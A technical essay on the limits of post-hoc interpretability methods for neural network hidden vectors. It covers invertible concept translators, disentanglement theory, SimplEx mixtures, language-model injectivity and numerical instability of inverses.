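Rombach and colleagues exclude unnatural images because they want only codes that are likely given the autoencoder's training data. Feather and colleagues object that such a restriction hides how far a network's invariances differ from ours. When they added a penalty for rough images to their own search, people recognised more of the metamers, although the network had not changed.

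This can mislead the user. Suppose that every animal with a cat's fur in the training photographs also has a cat's shape, and that h depends only on the fur. All the natural images that match h then show cat-shaped animals. Because the shape stays constant across the samples, the user concludes that h contains it. A metamer could reveal the mistake by showing the same fur in a meaningless arrangement.

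A property that stays constant across natural samples is either encoded in h or predictable from h in the training images. Properties that vary are easier to interpret. If two samples differ in colour and both map back to h, the network gives differently coloured images the same vector, regardless of how the user found the samples.

Metamers can mislead in the opposite direction. A search that starts from noise can easily end at an image that still looks like noise, even if many natural images also match. Feather and colleagues acknowledge that their search may not sample all metamers evenly. Finding an unrecognisable metamer proves that one exists, but not that the network discards shape information from the photographs it normally processes.

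Which images to include depends on the inputs the network will receive. If a camera always photographs the same kind of product under the same lights, natural samples that pass the re-encoding check cover most of what matters. If the inputs may change, or someone may try to fool the network, the unnatural matches matter too. A user can look for both kinds by running the pixel search without a penalty from both a decoded sample and noise, then comparing the images that end up closest to h.

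## Whether the factors are really disentangled

Many of the results so far depend on the labels of T's factors being right. Esser and colleagues describe their factors as disentangled, but Liu and colleagues note that this word has no generally accepted definition. It can refer to at least three claims:

- **Independence.** Across the data, the value of one factor gives no information about the others.
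- **Content.** The digit block contains everything h holds about the digit and nothing about other concepts.
- **Separate editing.** Changing the digit block and applying T⁻¹ changes the digit but leaves the colour, slant and so on as they were.

Esser and colleagues want users to be able to change each factor separately, and write that this implies the factors are independent. But a user can also separately edit factors that are correlated in the data, such as beard and gender, if each has its own coordinate. Independence doesn't imply that factors can be edited separately either.

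### Rotating independent factors

Suppose two coordinates of u represent the slant and the thickness of a digit's strokes, and both are standard normal and independent. Rotating the axes by 45° gives the new coordinates (slant + thickness)/√2 and (slant − thickness)/√2. These are also standard normal and independent, and the rotation leaves the unsupervised loss unchanged. But raising the first new coordinate by 1 changes the slant and the thickness by 0.71 each. Independence therefore can't identify which axes separate slant from thickness.

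This also happens in practice. Sorrenson, Rother and Köthe (2020), in *Disentanglement by Nonlinear ICA with General Incompressible-flow Networks (GIN)*, mention an earlier invertible network that found meaningful variables in MNIST digits, but these variables were rotated away from the axes.

Choosing a distribution that looks different after a rotation, such as a uniform distribution on a square, does not avoid the problem. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proved that, for any two or more independent factors with a probability density, infinitely many invertible maps mix every factor with every other and leave the joint distribution unchanged.

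One way to build such a map is to convert each factor to the standard normal value with the same percentile, rotate, and convert back. For two factors that are uniform between 0 and 1, the point (0.84, 0.50) becomes (1, 0), then (0.71, 0.71) after a 45° rotation, and finally (0.76, 0.76). Both sets of factors can generate exactly the same distribution of images, so a method that receives only images cannot determine which set is the real one.

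### Unsupervised methods in practice

The theorem covers arbitrary data and models, so a method could still succeed on real images if its architecture happened to favour the meaningful axes. To test this, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models on seven datasets with known factors. They used six versions of the variational autoencoder, whose encoder outputs a probability distribution over codes instead of a single code. They trained each version with six settings for the strength of its extra training penalty and 50 random seeds, then scored the models with six disentanglement metrics.

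The choice of method explained only 37% of the variance in the scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%. The rest was due to the random seed, and a run with a bad setting and a lucky seed often beat one with a good setting and an unlucky seed.

The researchers also tested whether a user could find a good setting by trying settings on data with known factors. They took the best-scoring setting for one seed and compared it with a randomly chosen setting on another seed.

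| Where they applied the chosen setting | How often it did at least as well as a random choice |
|---|---|
| Same dataset, same metric | 80.7% |
| Same dataset, different metric | 62.6% |
| Different dataset, same metric | 59.3% |
| Different dataset, different metric | 54.9% |

One of the last two rows applies to a user with unlabelled data, and in both the advantage over chance is small. Scores that need no labels, such as the reconstruction error, did not reliably identify good models either.

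Even independence was harder to achieve than it seemed. Most methods made samples from the encoder's distribution less correlated, but the mean of that distribution, which people normally use as the representation, often became more correlated. T does not have this problem because it returns a single vector. Esser and colleagues write that T can produce disentangled factors without any examples of concepts, but their argument supports only independence.

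### What the pairs rule out

Pairs of images that share a concept remove much of this freedom. Suppose that between two images of the same digit, one coordinate of the digit block has a correlation of 0.9 and one coordinate of the residual factor has a correlation of 0. Rotating these two axes by an angle θ reduces the digit coordinate's correlation to 0.9 · cos²θ, which raises the pair loss at the paper's setting of σ = 0.9.

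| Rotation | Correlation of the digit coordinate | Its average cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 10° | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| 45° | 0.45 | 2.63 |
| 90° | 0 | 4.76 |

The other loss terms do not change, because every coordinate still has a variance of 1. The pairs therefore separate the digit block from the rest, which supports the claim about content. A rotation within a block still does not change the loss, so the individual coordinates of the digit block need not mean anything.

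### A rotation that the pairs miss

Separate editing can still fail. *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* (Shu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) proves this for a general class of models, using a rotation whose angle depends on the shared concept. Its example has points spread evenly over a disc. The following calculation, which is in neither paper, applies the idea to the pair loss of Esser and colleagues.

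Start with a T whose factors are perfect in all three senses. Keep the digit block u_F and every other named factor, but replace the residual factor u₀ with

u₀′ = R(u_F) u₀,

where R(u_F) is a rotation by an angle that depends on the digit. None of the terms in the pair loss changes:

- A rotation preserves length, so ‖u₀′‖² = ‖u₀‖² for both images.
- The terms for the named factors are the same because those factors are the same.
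- The new step preserves volume. Its matrix of derivatives has zeros on one side of the diagonal blocks, which are an identity matrix and a rotation, so its determinant is 1.

The loss is therefore identical for each pair, so more data would not help. The architecture does not prevent the rotation either. Coupling layers can compute it as a sequence of three shears, each of which is a coupling step with a scale of 1.

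Suppose that u₀ consists of slant and thickness, both measured from the average, and that the angle is 0° for sevens and 90° for threes. A slanted seven of average thickness has the residual (1, 0), which T leaves unchanged. If the user then replaces the digit block with that of a three, T⁻¹ undoes a 90° rotation that never took place and turns (1, 0) into (0, −1). The user expected a slanted three of average thickness but gets an upright three with thin strokes.

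Swapping the original digit block back in restores the seven exactly, so this check does not reveal the fault. Trying to predict the digit from the residual factor does not reveal it either, because u₀′ is standard normal for every digit.

The same trick does not work between two named factors. Suppose T left the colour block unchanged for half of the digits and rotated it by 90° for the others. Training includes pairs that share a colour but have independent digits, and in half of those pairs the two colour blocks would have different rotations. The average correlation would fall from 0.9 to 0.45, and the loss per coordinate would rise from 0.50 to 2.63. The loss does not penalise such rotations of the residual factor, because no pairs share it.

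This matters most for AnimalFaces, where species is the only named factor. The published swaps kept the direction the animal was looking, but the loss does not require them to.

### Consistency and restrictiveness

Shu and colleagues divide disentanglement into two properties. The digit block is *consistent* if the digit stays the same whenever the block does, even if the other factors change. It is *restricted* if changing the block changes nothing except the digit. Neither property implies the other. In the example with the rotated residual, the digit block is consistent but not restricted.

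They prove that training on pairs that share only the digit guarantees consistency but not restrictiveness. Training on pairs that differ only in the digit guarantees restrictiveness but not consistency. If there are pairs for every factor, consistency for all factors implies restrictiveness for all of them.

The paper loosens the definition for variables that nobody can label or match, such as everything in T's residual factor. Changing a named factor may then also change these variables, but it must not change the other named factors. Even under ideal conditions, pairs that share one named concept could give T only this weaker guarantee.

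The two sketches in each roundness pair differ only in that concept, so a residual factor that rotated with roundness would raise the pair's loss. The roundness block could still be inconsistent, because T could instead rotate that block by an angle that depends on the residual. The same block value could then correspond to different degrees of roundness in different images.

Using both kinds of pairs closes both gaps. This is easy for colour in ColorMNIST, since one can colour the same drawing in two different colours. It is much harder for the digit, because no real image shows the same handwriting with a three in place of a seven.

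In practice, the two properties often occur together. Shu and colleagues trained 864 models, each with supervision aimed at only one property, and found that the two properties were strongly correlated. They attribute this to the models' built-in preferences and leave the reason as an open question. Similar preferences may explain why the Heidelberg swaps look right. However, some of the models released by Locatello and colleagues have one property without the other. In one, a coordinate always determined an object's colour, but changing it could also change the object's type.

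The guarantees also require assumptions that T meets only in part. One is that every factor can be recovered from the data, which for T are the hidden vectors. This fails for colour if the classifier has discarded it. Another is that the trained model matches the distribution of the pairs exactly, which is impossible for the classifier's digit block of 22 coordinates. Two random images of the same digit have similar values of u only because of the averages for that digit, and ten averages can differ along at most nine directions. If the 22 coordinates are uncorrelated and have variance 1, their average correlation between the two images is therefore at most 9/22, or 0.41, whereas the model assumes 0.9. The block must contain much besides the digit's identity.

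### Pairs with unknown shared factors

Locatello, Poole and colleagues (2020), in *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, prove a stronger result for pairs of images without annotations. They assume it is known how many factors differ between the two images, but not which ones. If the learned model matches the data, each of its coordinates is a one-to-one function of a single true factor.

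The proof assumes that the factors are independent and continuous, that the images are a smooth function of them with a smooth inverse, and that there is unlimited data. The set of shared factors must also vary enough between pairs to single out each factor. Suppose the factors are digit, colour and handwriting, and each pair differs in exactly one of them. Each pair then shares digit and colour, digit and handwriting, or colour and handwriting. Any two of these sets have exactly one factor in common, so each factor can be identified.

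T has the advantage of being trained on pairs labelled with the concept they share. But the ColorMNIST pairs share either the digit or the colour and never the handwriting, so the theorem's condition fails for the residual factor. The digit is also not continuous.

Locatello and colleagues compared 6,000 models trained on pairs with 9,000 unsupervised ones, on five datasets. Their method compares the two codes of a pair, treats the most similar coordinates as shared, and averages them. It consistently outperformed the unsupervised methods. The reconstruction loss on pairs was also good enough to select models without labels. However, the datasets had known factors, and only one contained photographs of a real robot scene. The other four contained simpler benchmark images, so the results may not carry over to celebrity faces.

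### Nonlinear independent component analysis

Independent component analysis (ICA) is an older set of methods for recovering independent sources from a mixture, such as separate voices from the recordings of several microphones. This is possible for linear mixtures of non-normal sources but not for nonlinear mixtures in general. More recent results show that it is possible for nonlinear mixtures when each data point comes with an extra observation, such as a class label.

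Sorrenson and colleagues extend these results to invertible networks. They assume that, within each class, the true factors are independent and normally distributed, with means and variances that vary between classes. Their theorem requires at least 2n + 1 classes for n factors. With unlimited data and perfect training, each true factor equals one learned coordinate, apart from a shift and a change of scale, and the remaining coordinates contain only noise.

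T does not meet these conditions, because it uses one standard normal distribution for all classes. The label only determines which images form a pair. To use the theorem, one would have to give every class its own means and variances, as Sorrenson and colleagues do in their network, GIN.

On artificial data with two true factors hidden among eight dimensions of noise, GIN recovered both. It needed only three classes, although the theorem requires five, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary. On 240,000 handwritten digits from the EMNIST collection, GIN found 22 meaningful variables, the first eight of which describe global properties such as slant and width. T leaves these properties in its residual factor. The theorem would require 45 classes for 22 factors, but there are only ten digits, so the theorem does not fully explain GIN's success.

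When the classes were too far apart in the space of the true factors, GIN split a factor that different classes shared into two or more coordinates. The rotated residual is a similar fault, with slant in one coordinate for sevens and in another for threes. Classifiers tend to push classes apart in their last hidden layer, which may make this fault more likely there than in an autoencoder.

### Concepts that are correlated in the data

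When concepts are correlated, making the factors independent conflicts with letting users edit each concept separately. Suppose beard and gender are two normally distributed numbers, b and g, with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.6. The factors g and (b − 0.6g)/0.8 are independent. But if a user raises g by 1 and keeps the other factor fixed, b rises by 0.6, so editing the gender also changes the beard.

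The pair loss reduces this effect but doesn't remove it. Two photographs with the same beard but different genders differ in (b − 0.6g)/0.8, which raises the loss. Suppose half of the pairs match exactly in beard, the other half match exactly in gender, and the beard factor always has a variance of 1. Subtracting 0.2g from b then gives a lower loss than subtracting nothing or 0.6g. Training would therefore leave some gender in the beard factor even with perfectly matched pairs.

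The definitions of consistency and restrictiveness do not require the factors to be independent. Shu and colleagues do require that any combination of factors that occurs can be reached from any other by changing one set of factors at a time, passing only through combinations that occur. This condition would still hold if there were no bearded women, because a beardless woman and a bearded man are both one step from a beardless man. If every man had a beard and no woman did, there would be no such path between a man and a woman.

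For some concepts, separate editing isn't desirable. Liu and colleagues give the example of a heart and its ventricles, where removing the heart from a scan has to remove the ventricles too.

### Pairs that share more than the intended concept

Esser and colleagues allow the two images in a pair to share more than one concept, but the pair loss doesn't distinguish the one the user meant from the others. For instance, encoding a background typical of one species in the species block adds little to the loss, because the two images usually share that background. A separate background factor with its own pairs would counteract this, but only if the user thinks of the background first, because the background block would then have to encode that information.

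In 2020, Locatello and colleagues tested the effect of a related mistake. They gave two older methods pairs that could differ in several factors, but named only one of the differences. This significantly reduced the disentanglement scores, especially on datasets with more factors. Their own method estimates which factors each pair shares and does not rely on such annotations.

### Measuring the three claims

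The existing metrics mostly compare single coordinates with known factors. The mutual information gap, for example, measures how much more information about a factor the best coordinate contains than the second-best one. Modularity measures whether each coordinate depends on only one factor. In the 2018 study, all the metrics except modularity were correlated with each other, but how strongly they were correlated varied between datasets. The longer version, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), adds that the metrics differ systematically and do not always agree on which models are disentangled.

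These metrics need changes before they suit T. A digit block that spreads the digit over many coordinates would get a poor mutual information gap even if the block were perfect. Scoring whole blocks would avoid this. Metrics based on mutual information also penalise a perfect code when the true factors are correlated. If the user has labels only for digit and colour, block versions of these metrics could give the T with the rotated residual a perfect score.

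Shu and colleagues propose a consistency score that can be computed from pairs alone. Take the average squared difference in a block between two images that share the concept, divide it by the same average for two random images, and subtract the result from one. If every coordinate has the same variance, this score equals the average correlation between the paired images. A score of 0.4 would therefore be close to the maximum for the classifier's 22-coordinate digit block and would not mean that training had failed. The corresponding score for restrictiveness requires pairs that share everything except the concept.

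Esser and colleagues report none of these scores, but a user with a trained T could test each claim. To check independence, the user could combine the digit block of one image with the colour block of another and train a classifier to distinguish these mixtures from real vectors. If the classifier does better than guessing on new examples, the blocks are dependent. To check what each block contains, the user could train classifiers to predict every known concept from every block and compare their accuracy with that of classifiers trained on h.

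With an autoencoder, one can test separate editing by measuring slant and thickness in the decoded images before and after many digit swaps. A classifier has no decoder, but one can train a model to predict slant from the residual factor of sevens and then apply it to threes. In the example with the 90° rotation, this model's predictions would follow the thickness of the threes instead of their slant. If the predictions are accurate for every digit, the residual factor represents slant in the same way for all of them. This test only works if the classifier's hidden vectors still contain the slant, so the user should first check that the model predicts it for sevens it wasn't trained on.

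## What these explanations cannot show about a model

Even if T passes every test of its factors and a SimplEx mixture rebuilds h almost exactly, the user has only a good description of one hidden vector. They still don't know whether the network uses the information in that vector, or how the network computed it.

### What each step needs access to

Both approaches start from the hidden vector h, so neither works on a model that returns only labels. Some services, however, return this vector for a text or image as an "embedding" without revealing the network behind it.

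| What the user can obtain | SimplEx mixture | Feature scores | Training T | Testing an edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | No | No | No | No |
| h for any input | Yes | Slowly | Yes | No |
| h, and the output for any edited h | Yes | Slowly | Yes | Yes |
| The whole network | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Computing the feature scores is slow without the network's gradients because the user has to change one pixel at a time and run the network again to get h. For an MNIST image with 784 pixels and the 200 points that Crabbé and colleagues use along each line, this takes about 157,000 runs per corpus image. With gradients, it takes 200 forward and backward passes.

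A full list of output scores can sometimes replace h. For example, a language model might use a linear step to turn its last hidden vector of 4,096 numbers into scores for 128,000 possible tokens. Because there are so many more scores than hidden numbers, this step normally loses no information, so a mixture that rebuilds the scores exactly also rebuilds h. This doesn't work for the digit classifier, because its ten scores cannot determine its 64 hidden numbers.

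SimplEx's bound on the output error applies only when the step from the hidden layer to the output is linear. If the representation comes from an earlier layer, the layers after it could turn a small residual into a large output error. The user can measure that error by running the mixture ĥ through those layers and comparing the result with the real output, but this checks only one case at a time.

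### Information that is present but not used

T can find a concept in h that the rest of the network doesn't use, such as a colour that changes h only in directions that don't affect the scores. T is also much more flexible than a linear head, so it may extract a concept from a complicated pattern that the head cannot use.

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that in a standard decoder-only transformer, the usual design for text generation, two different prompts almost surely produce different hidden vectors at the last token. The squared distance between the two vectors is a real-analytic (very smooth) function of the network's weights, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. Some weights separate the two prompts, which rules out the first case. Random starting weights have zero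 probability of landing in a set with no volume, and ordinary gradient training doesn't move them into it.

The researchers also compared 100,000 prompts with each other, about 5 billion pairs, and found no two with the same vector. In the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart, a thousand times their threshold for a collision. They then recovered prompts exactly by trying candidate tokens one position at a time until the hidden vector matched. For GPT-2 Small, this worked on all 100 prompts of 20 tokens, in 28 seconds on average. The method requires the hidden vectors at every position, although by the theorem the last one is enough in principle. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) also considers the inverse of such models and identifies computing it efficiently as the difficulty.

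If h determines the whole prompt, it also determines whether the prompt has an odd number of commas. With enough capacity and data, a translator could learn a factor that encodes this, even if the model never uses it.

The theorem assumes that hidden vectors are exact real numbers, but computers store them with limited precision. At 16 bits per number, the last vector of Llama-3.1-8B has 65,536 bits, while specifying an arbitrary sequence of 4,000 tokens from its vocabulary takes about 68,000. Some long prompts must therefore share a vector, though most of those prompts would be gibberish. The mismatch is much larger for the digit classifier, where an image has 18,816 bits and h has 2,048 (at 32 bits per number), so the network cannot keep everything about every possible image. Nikolaou and colleagues leave vision transformers as an open problem.

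An appendix to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches how to extend the theorem from hidden vectors to the model's output probabilities. If the extension is right, every detail of the prompt changes those probabilities at least slightly, so in a strict sense the model "uses" all of it. It is therefore more useful to ask how much a concept matters than whether it matters.

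### Edited vectors that the model never produces

The best way to measure how much a network uses a factor is to change that factor and see how much the output changes, as Esser and colleagues did with the digit and colour factors. But the edited vector h* may be unlike any vector the network computes from a real image.

Suppose the later layers compute h₁ + 10 · max(0, h₂ − 3), and h₂ lies between −2 and 2 for every real image, so it never affects the output for those images. If an edit sets h₂ to 4, the output jumps by 10 and the user wrongly concludes that h₂ matters. A linear head is equally sensitive to h₂ at every value, so the problem is more serious at earlier layers. Even with a linear head, an edit can be larger than any difference between real images.

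Esser and colleagues argue that their edits stay among realistic vectors, because points along straight lines in u always decoded to meaningful images. This is reasonable evidence for the autoencoder, although a decoder may turn an unusual vector into a clean picture. It isn't evidence for a classifier, which has no decoder.

In their FaceNet experiment, Rombach and colleagues avoided the problem by editing the code of a separate autoencoder, decoding it into an image and running that image through the whole of FaceNet. FaceNet therefore computes every hidden vector in this test from that image. The image may still be unusual, or the decoder may have changed more than the intended concept, but a person can at least inspect the image for such problems.

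A user who edits h directly can measure the distance from h* to the nearest hidden vector of a real image and compare it with the same distance for new real images. The corpus residual is less suitable because the corpus hull includes the empty space between clusters.

### The same vector from different computations

These explanations cannot distinguish between two networks that produce the same h for every image, even if the networks compute h differently. For example, one might recognise a seven by its strokes and the other by comparing the image with thousands of memorised templates. If their h always matches, they have the same SimplEx mixtures and the same T. Their projected Jacobians also agree, since these depend only on how h changes with the input.

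Explaining several layers, as Rombach and colleagues did for FaceNet and AlexNet, is a partial remedy. If colour is easy to recover at one layer and hard at the next, the user knows roughly where the network suppresses it, but not which filters do so or how.

Someone who only wants to know what a network answers may not need to know how it computes those answers, but this matters more to someone who wants to repair the network or predict its behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. Two networks can agree on every test image and still differ on smudged digits. Knowing that one of them relies on templates would be a reason to test them on such digits.

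### Rounding errors in the inverse

T is mathematically invertible, but a computer rounds the numbers it works with. *Understanding and Mitigating Exploding Inverses in Invertible Neural Networks* (Behrmann, Vicol and colleagues, 2020) shows that an inverse can magnify these rounding errors until the original input is lost. In the paper's simplest example, each coupling step multiplies a number by 0.1 and adds 0.123456789. The starting values 1 and 0.5 are 0.05 apart after one step and only 0.000000005 apart after eight. Neighbouring 32-bit numbers of that size are about 0.000000015 apart, so both values can round to the same number, and no inverse can then recover the two starting values.

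They also tested a published version of Glow, which uses the same kind of coupling layers as T and was trained on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. The table shows how often rebuilding an image from its translation gave an infinite error.

| Images | Infinite errors |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| House numbers | 0% |
| Places | 24.9% |
| Textures | 37.0% |
| Random noise | 100% |

A Residual Flow, an invertible network with limits on how much each layer can stretch its input, had no such failures.

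T's released code partly protects it by keeping every coupling scale above 0.37, so the scales in 12 blocks can shrink a coordinate by a factor of at most about 163,000. That would still use up five of the roughly seven digits in a 32-bit number, and the normalisation layers can shrink the coordinate further.

The training loss probably helps more, because its log-determinant term strongly penalises extreme shrinking. When Behrmann and colleagues trained an invertible classifier with affine coupling layers and no such loss, its reconstruction error became infinite. Adding the loss with a small weight reduced the error to 0.0013 without lowering the accuracy. But the loss is computed only on training data, so T's inverse is less trustworthy for unusual inputs and extreme edits. A user can check an edit by passing h* through T again to see whether it returns the edited factors.

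### Separate clusters and one normal distribution

A classifier tends to put the hidden vectors of each digit in a separate cluster, but the standard normal distribution is a single connected cloud. Because T⁻¹ is continuous, it cannot split the cloud into pieces and can only stretch it very thin between clusters. Cornish, Caterini and colleagues (2019) prove in *Relaxing Bijectivity Constraints with Continuously Indexed Normalising Flows* that as an invertible map gets closer to reproducing fully separate clusters, its most extreme stretching or squeezing must grow without limit.

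For example, let h be a single number that nearly always lies between −2 and −1 or between 1 and 2, with both ranges equally likely. If 1% of the values fall between −1 and 1, a perfect T squeezes this gap of width 2 into an interval about 0.025 wide around u = 0, and T⁻¹ stretches that interval by a factor of 80. If only 0.01% of the values fall in the gap, the factor is 8,000.

Editing factors can mislead a user about how sensitive the classifier is. A tiny change in a factor u across u = 0 moves the hidden vector h from one cluster to the other and flips the prediction. The classifier seems extremely sensitive to the factor, but the sudden jump comes from T⁻¹. A smoother T would avoid the jump but place more edited vectors in the gap between the clusters, where there is hardly any real data.

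Cornish and colleagues propose a family of invertible maps and use an extra random number to select one. In their tests, a version with 10 layers did better than an ordinary Residual Flow with 100. However, a hidden vector no longer has a single exact translation, which is a disadvantage for explanation. GIN also reduces the mismatch by giving each digit its own normal distribution, but this requires class labels.

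### Hidden vectors that fill only a thin part of their space

Some coordinates of h may hardly vary. If a ReLU unit is zero for every image, T can multiply that coordinate by any positive number c without changing ½‖u‖², while the other part of the loss, −log c, falls without limit as c grows. Training can therefore keep lowering the loss by scaling up a coordinate that carries no information. The same can happen when every coordinate varies but all the vectors lie on a flat or curved surface.

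Rombach and colleagues prevent this with a variational autoencoder, whose encoder adds random noise to every coordinate of the code a. If the noise in an otherwise constant coordinate has a variance of 0.01, the average loss for that coordinate is 0.005c² − log c. This loss is lowest at c = 10, so training can converge to a finite value of c.

They can do this because they train the autoencoder themselves. The classifier a user wants to explain usually has no such noise. The digit classifier's encoder, for example, outputs 64 plain numbers. The user could add a little noise to h while training T, but then T may fail to sort differences smaller than the noise into the right factors. The noise should at least be small enough to leave the classifier's scores almost unchanged.

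### Models that are interpretable by design

Rudin would avoid such problems by using a model that people can understand from the start. She argues that a post-hoc explanation must be wrong somewhere. She also points out that many datasets allow a large number of different models with nearly the same accuracy, and a set that large probably contains an interpretable one. For certain high-stakes decisions, she proposes that nobody should deploy a black box when an interpretable model performs equally well.

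Rombach and colleagues claim that designing a model to be interpretable always reduces its performance somewhat, while Crabbé and colleagues say only that it often does. Neither paper compares its networks with an interpretable model trained for the same task, so neither shows how large the loss would be.

Post-hoc methods still matter because many networks are already in use. If a hospital wants to know why its current model misjudged a patient, building a new interpretable model won't explain the error, although it may be the right choice for future patients. Post-hoc methods can also help people decide whether a network needs replacing.

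Prototype models are the interpretable alternative closest to SimplEx. They compare an input with learned typical examples and compute the answer from the similarities. This comparison is part of the model's computation, whereas SimplEx fits its mixture afterwards. Crabbé and colleagues object that using prototype models restricts the user to a family of models that may not suit the task.

Prototype models can mislead too. Hoffmann and colleagues (2021) studied ProtoPNet, a prototype network for images, and found that similarity in its hidden space can differ from similarity as people see it. JPEG compression artefacts, which people barely notice, could lead to comparisons that made no sense to a person. So a user of a prototype model knows that the similarity contributed to the answer, but may be wrong about what the similarity consists of. SimplEx users face the same uncertainty and also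 have to test whether the similarity matters to the prediction.

### Current large models

The original experiments used hidden vectors of 50 to 2,048 numbers. Llama-3.1-70B, a large open model from 2024, has 8,192 numbers per vector and produces one vector for each token at each of its 80 layers. A prompt of 1,000 tokens therefore gives 80,000 vectors, and the user has to choose which to explain.

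Nikolaou and colleagues included a compressed version of this model in their search for collisions and found none. They also recovered prompts exactly from compressed versions of models with up to 8 billion weights, using 50 prompts of 10 tokens for each. These experiments tested whether the information survives, and did not involve corpus mixtures or named factors. The flow-based steering methods for language models also lack named factors, and Zhang and colleagues tested named concepts only on a small sentence autoencoder.

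Finding pairs of texts that share exactly one concept would probably be a bigger obstacle than the size of T, because changing a single word can alter the topic, tone and grammar together. With the layer sizes used for ResNet-50, T has about 300 million weights, and the number grows with the square of the vector's length. For one layer of Llama-3.1-70B, T would have about 4.8 billion weights, or 7% as many as the model has.

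SimplEx needs no such training and would take little compute to run on a single vector, but the original work did not measure how well a few examples approximate vectors of this length.
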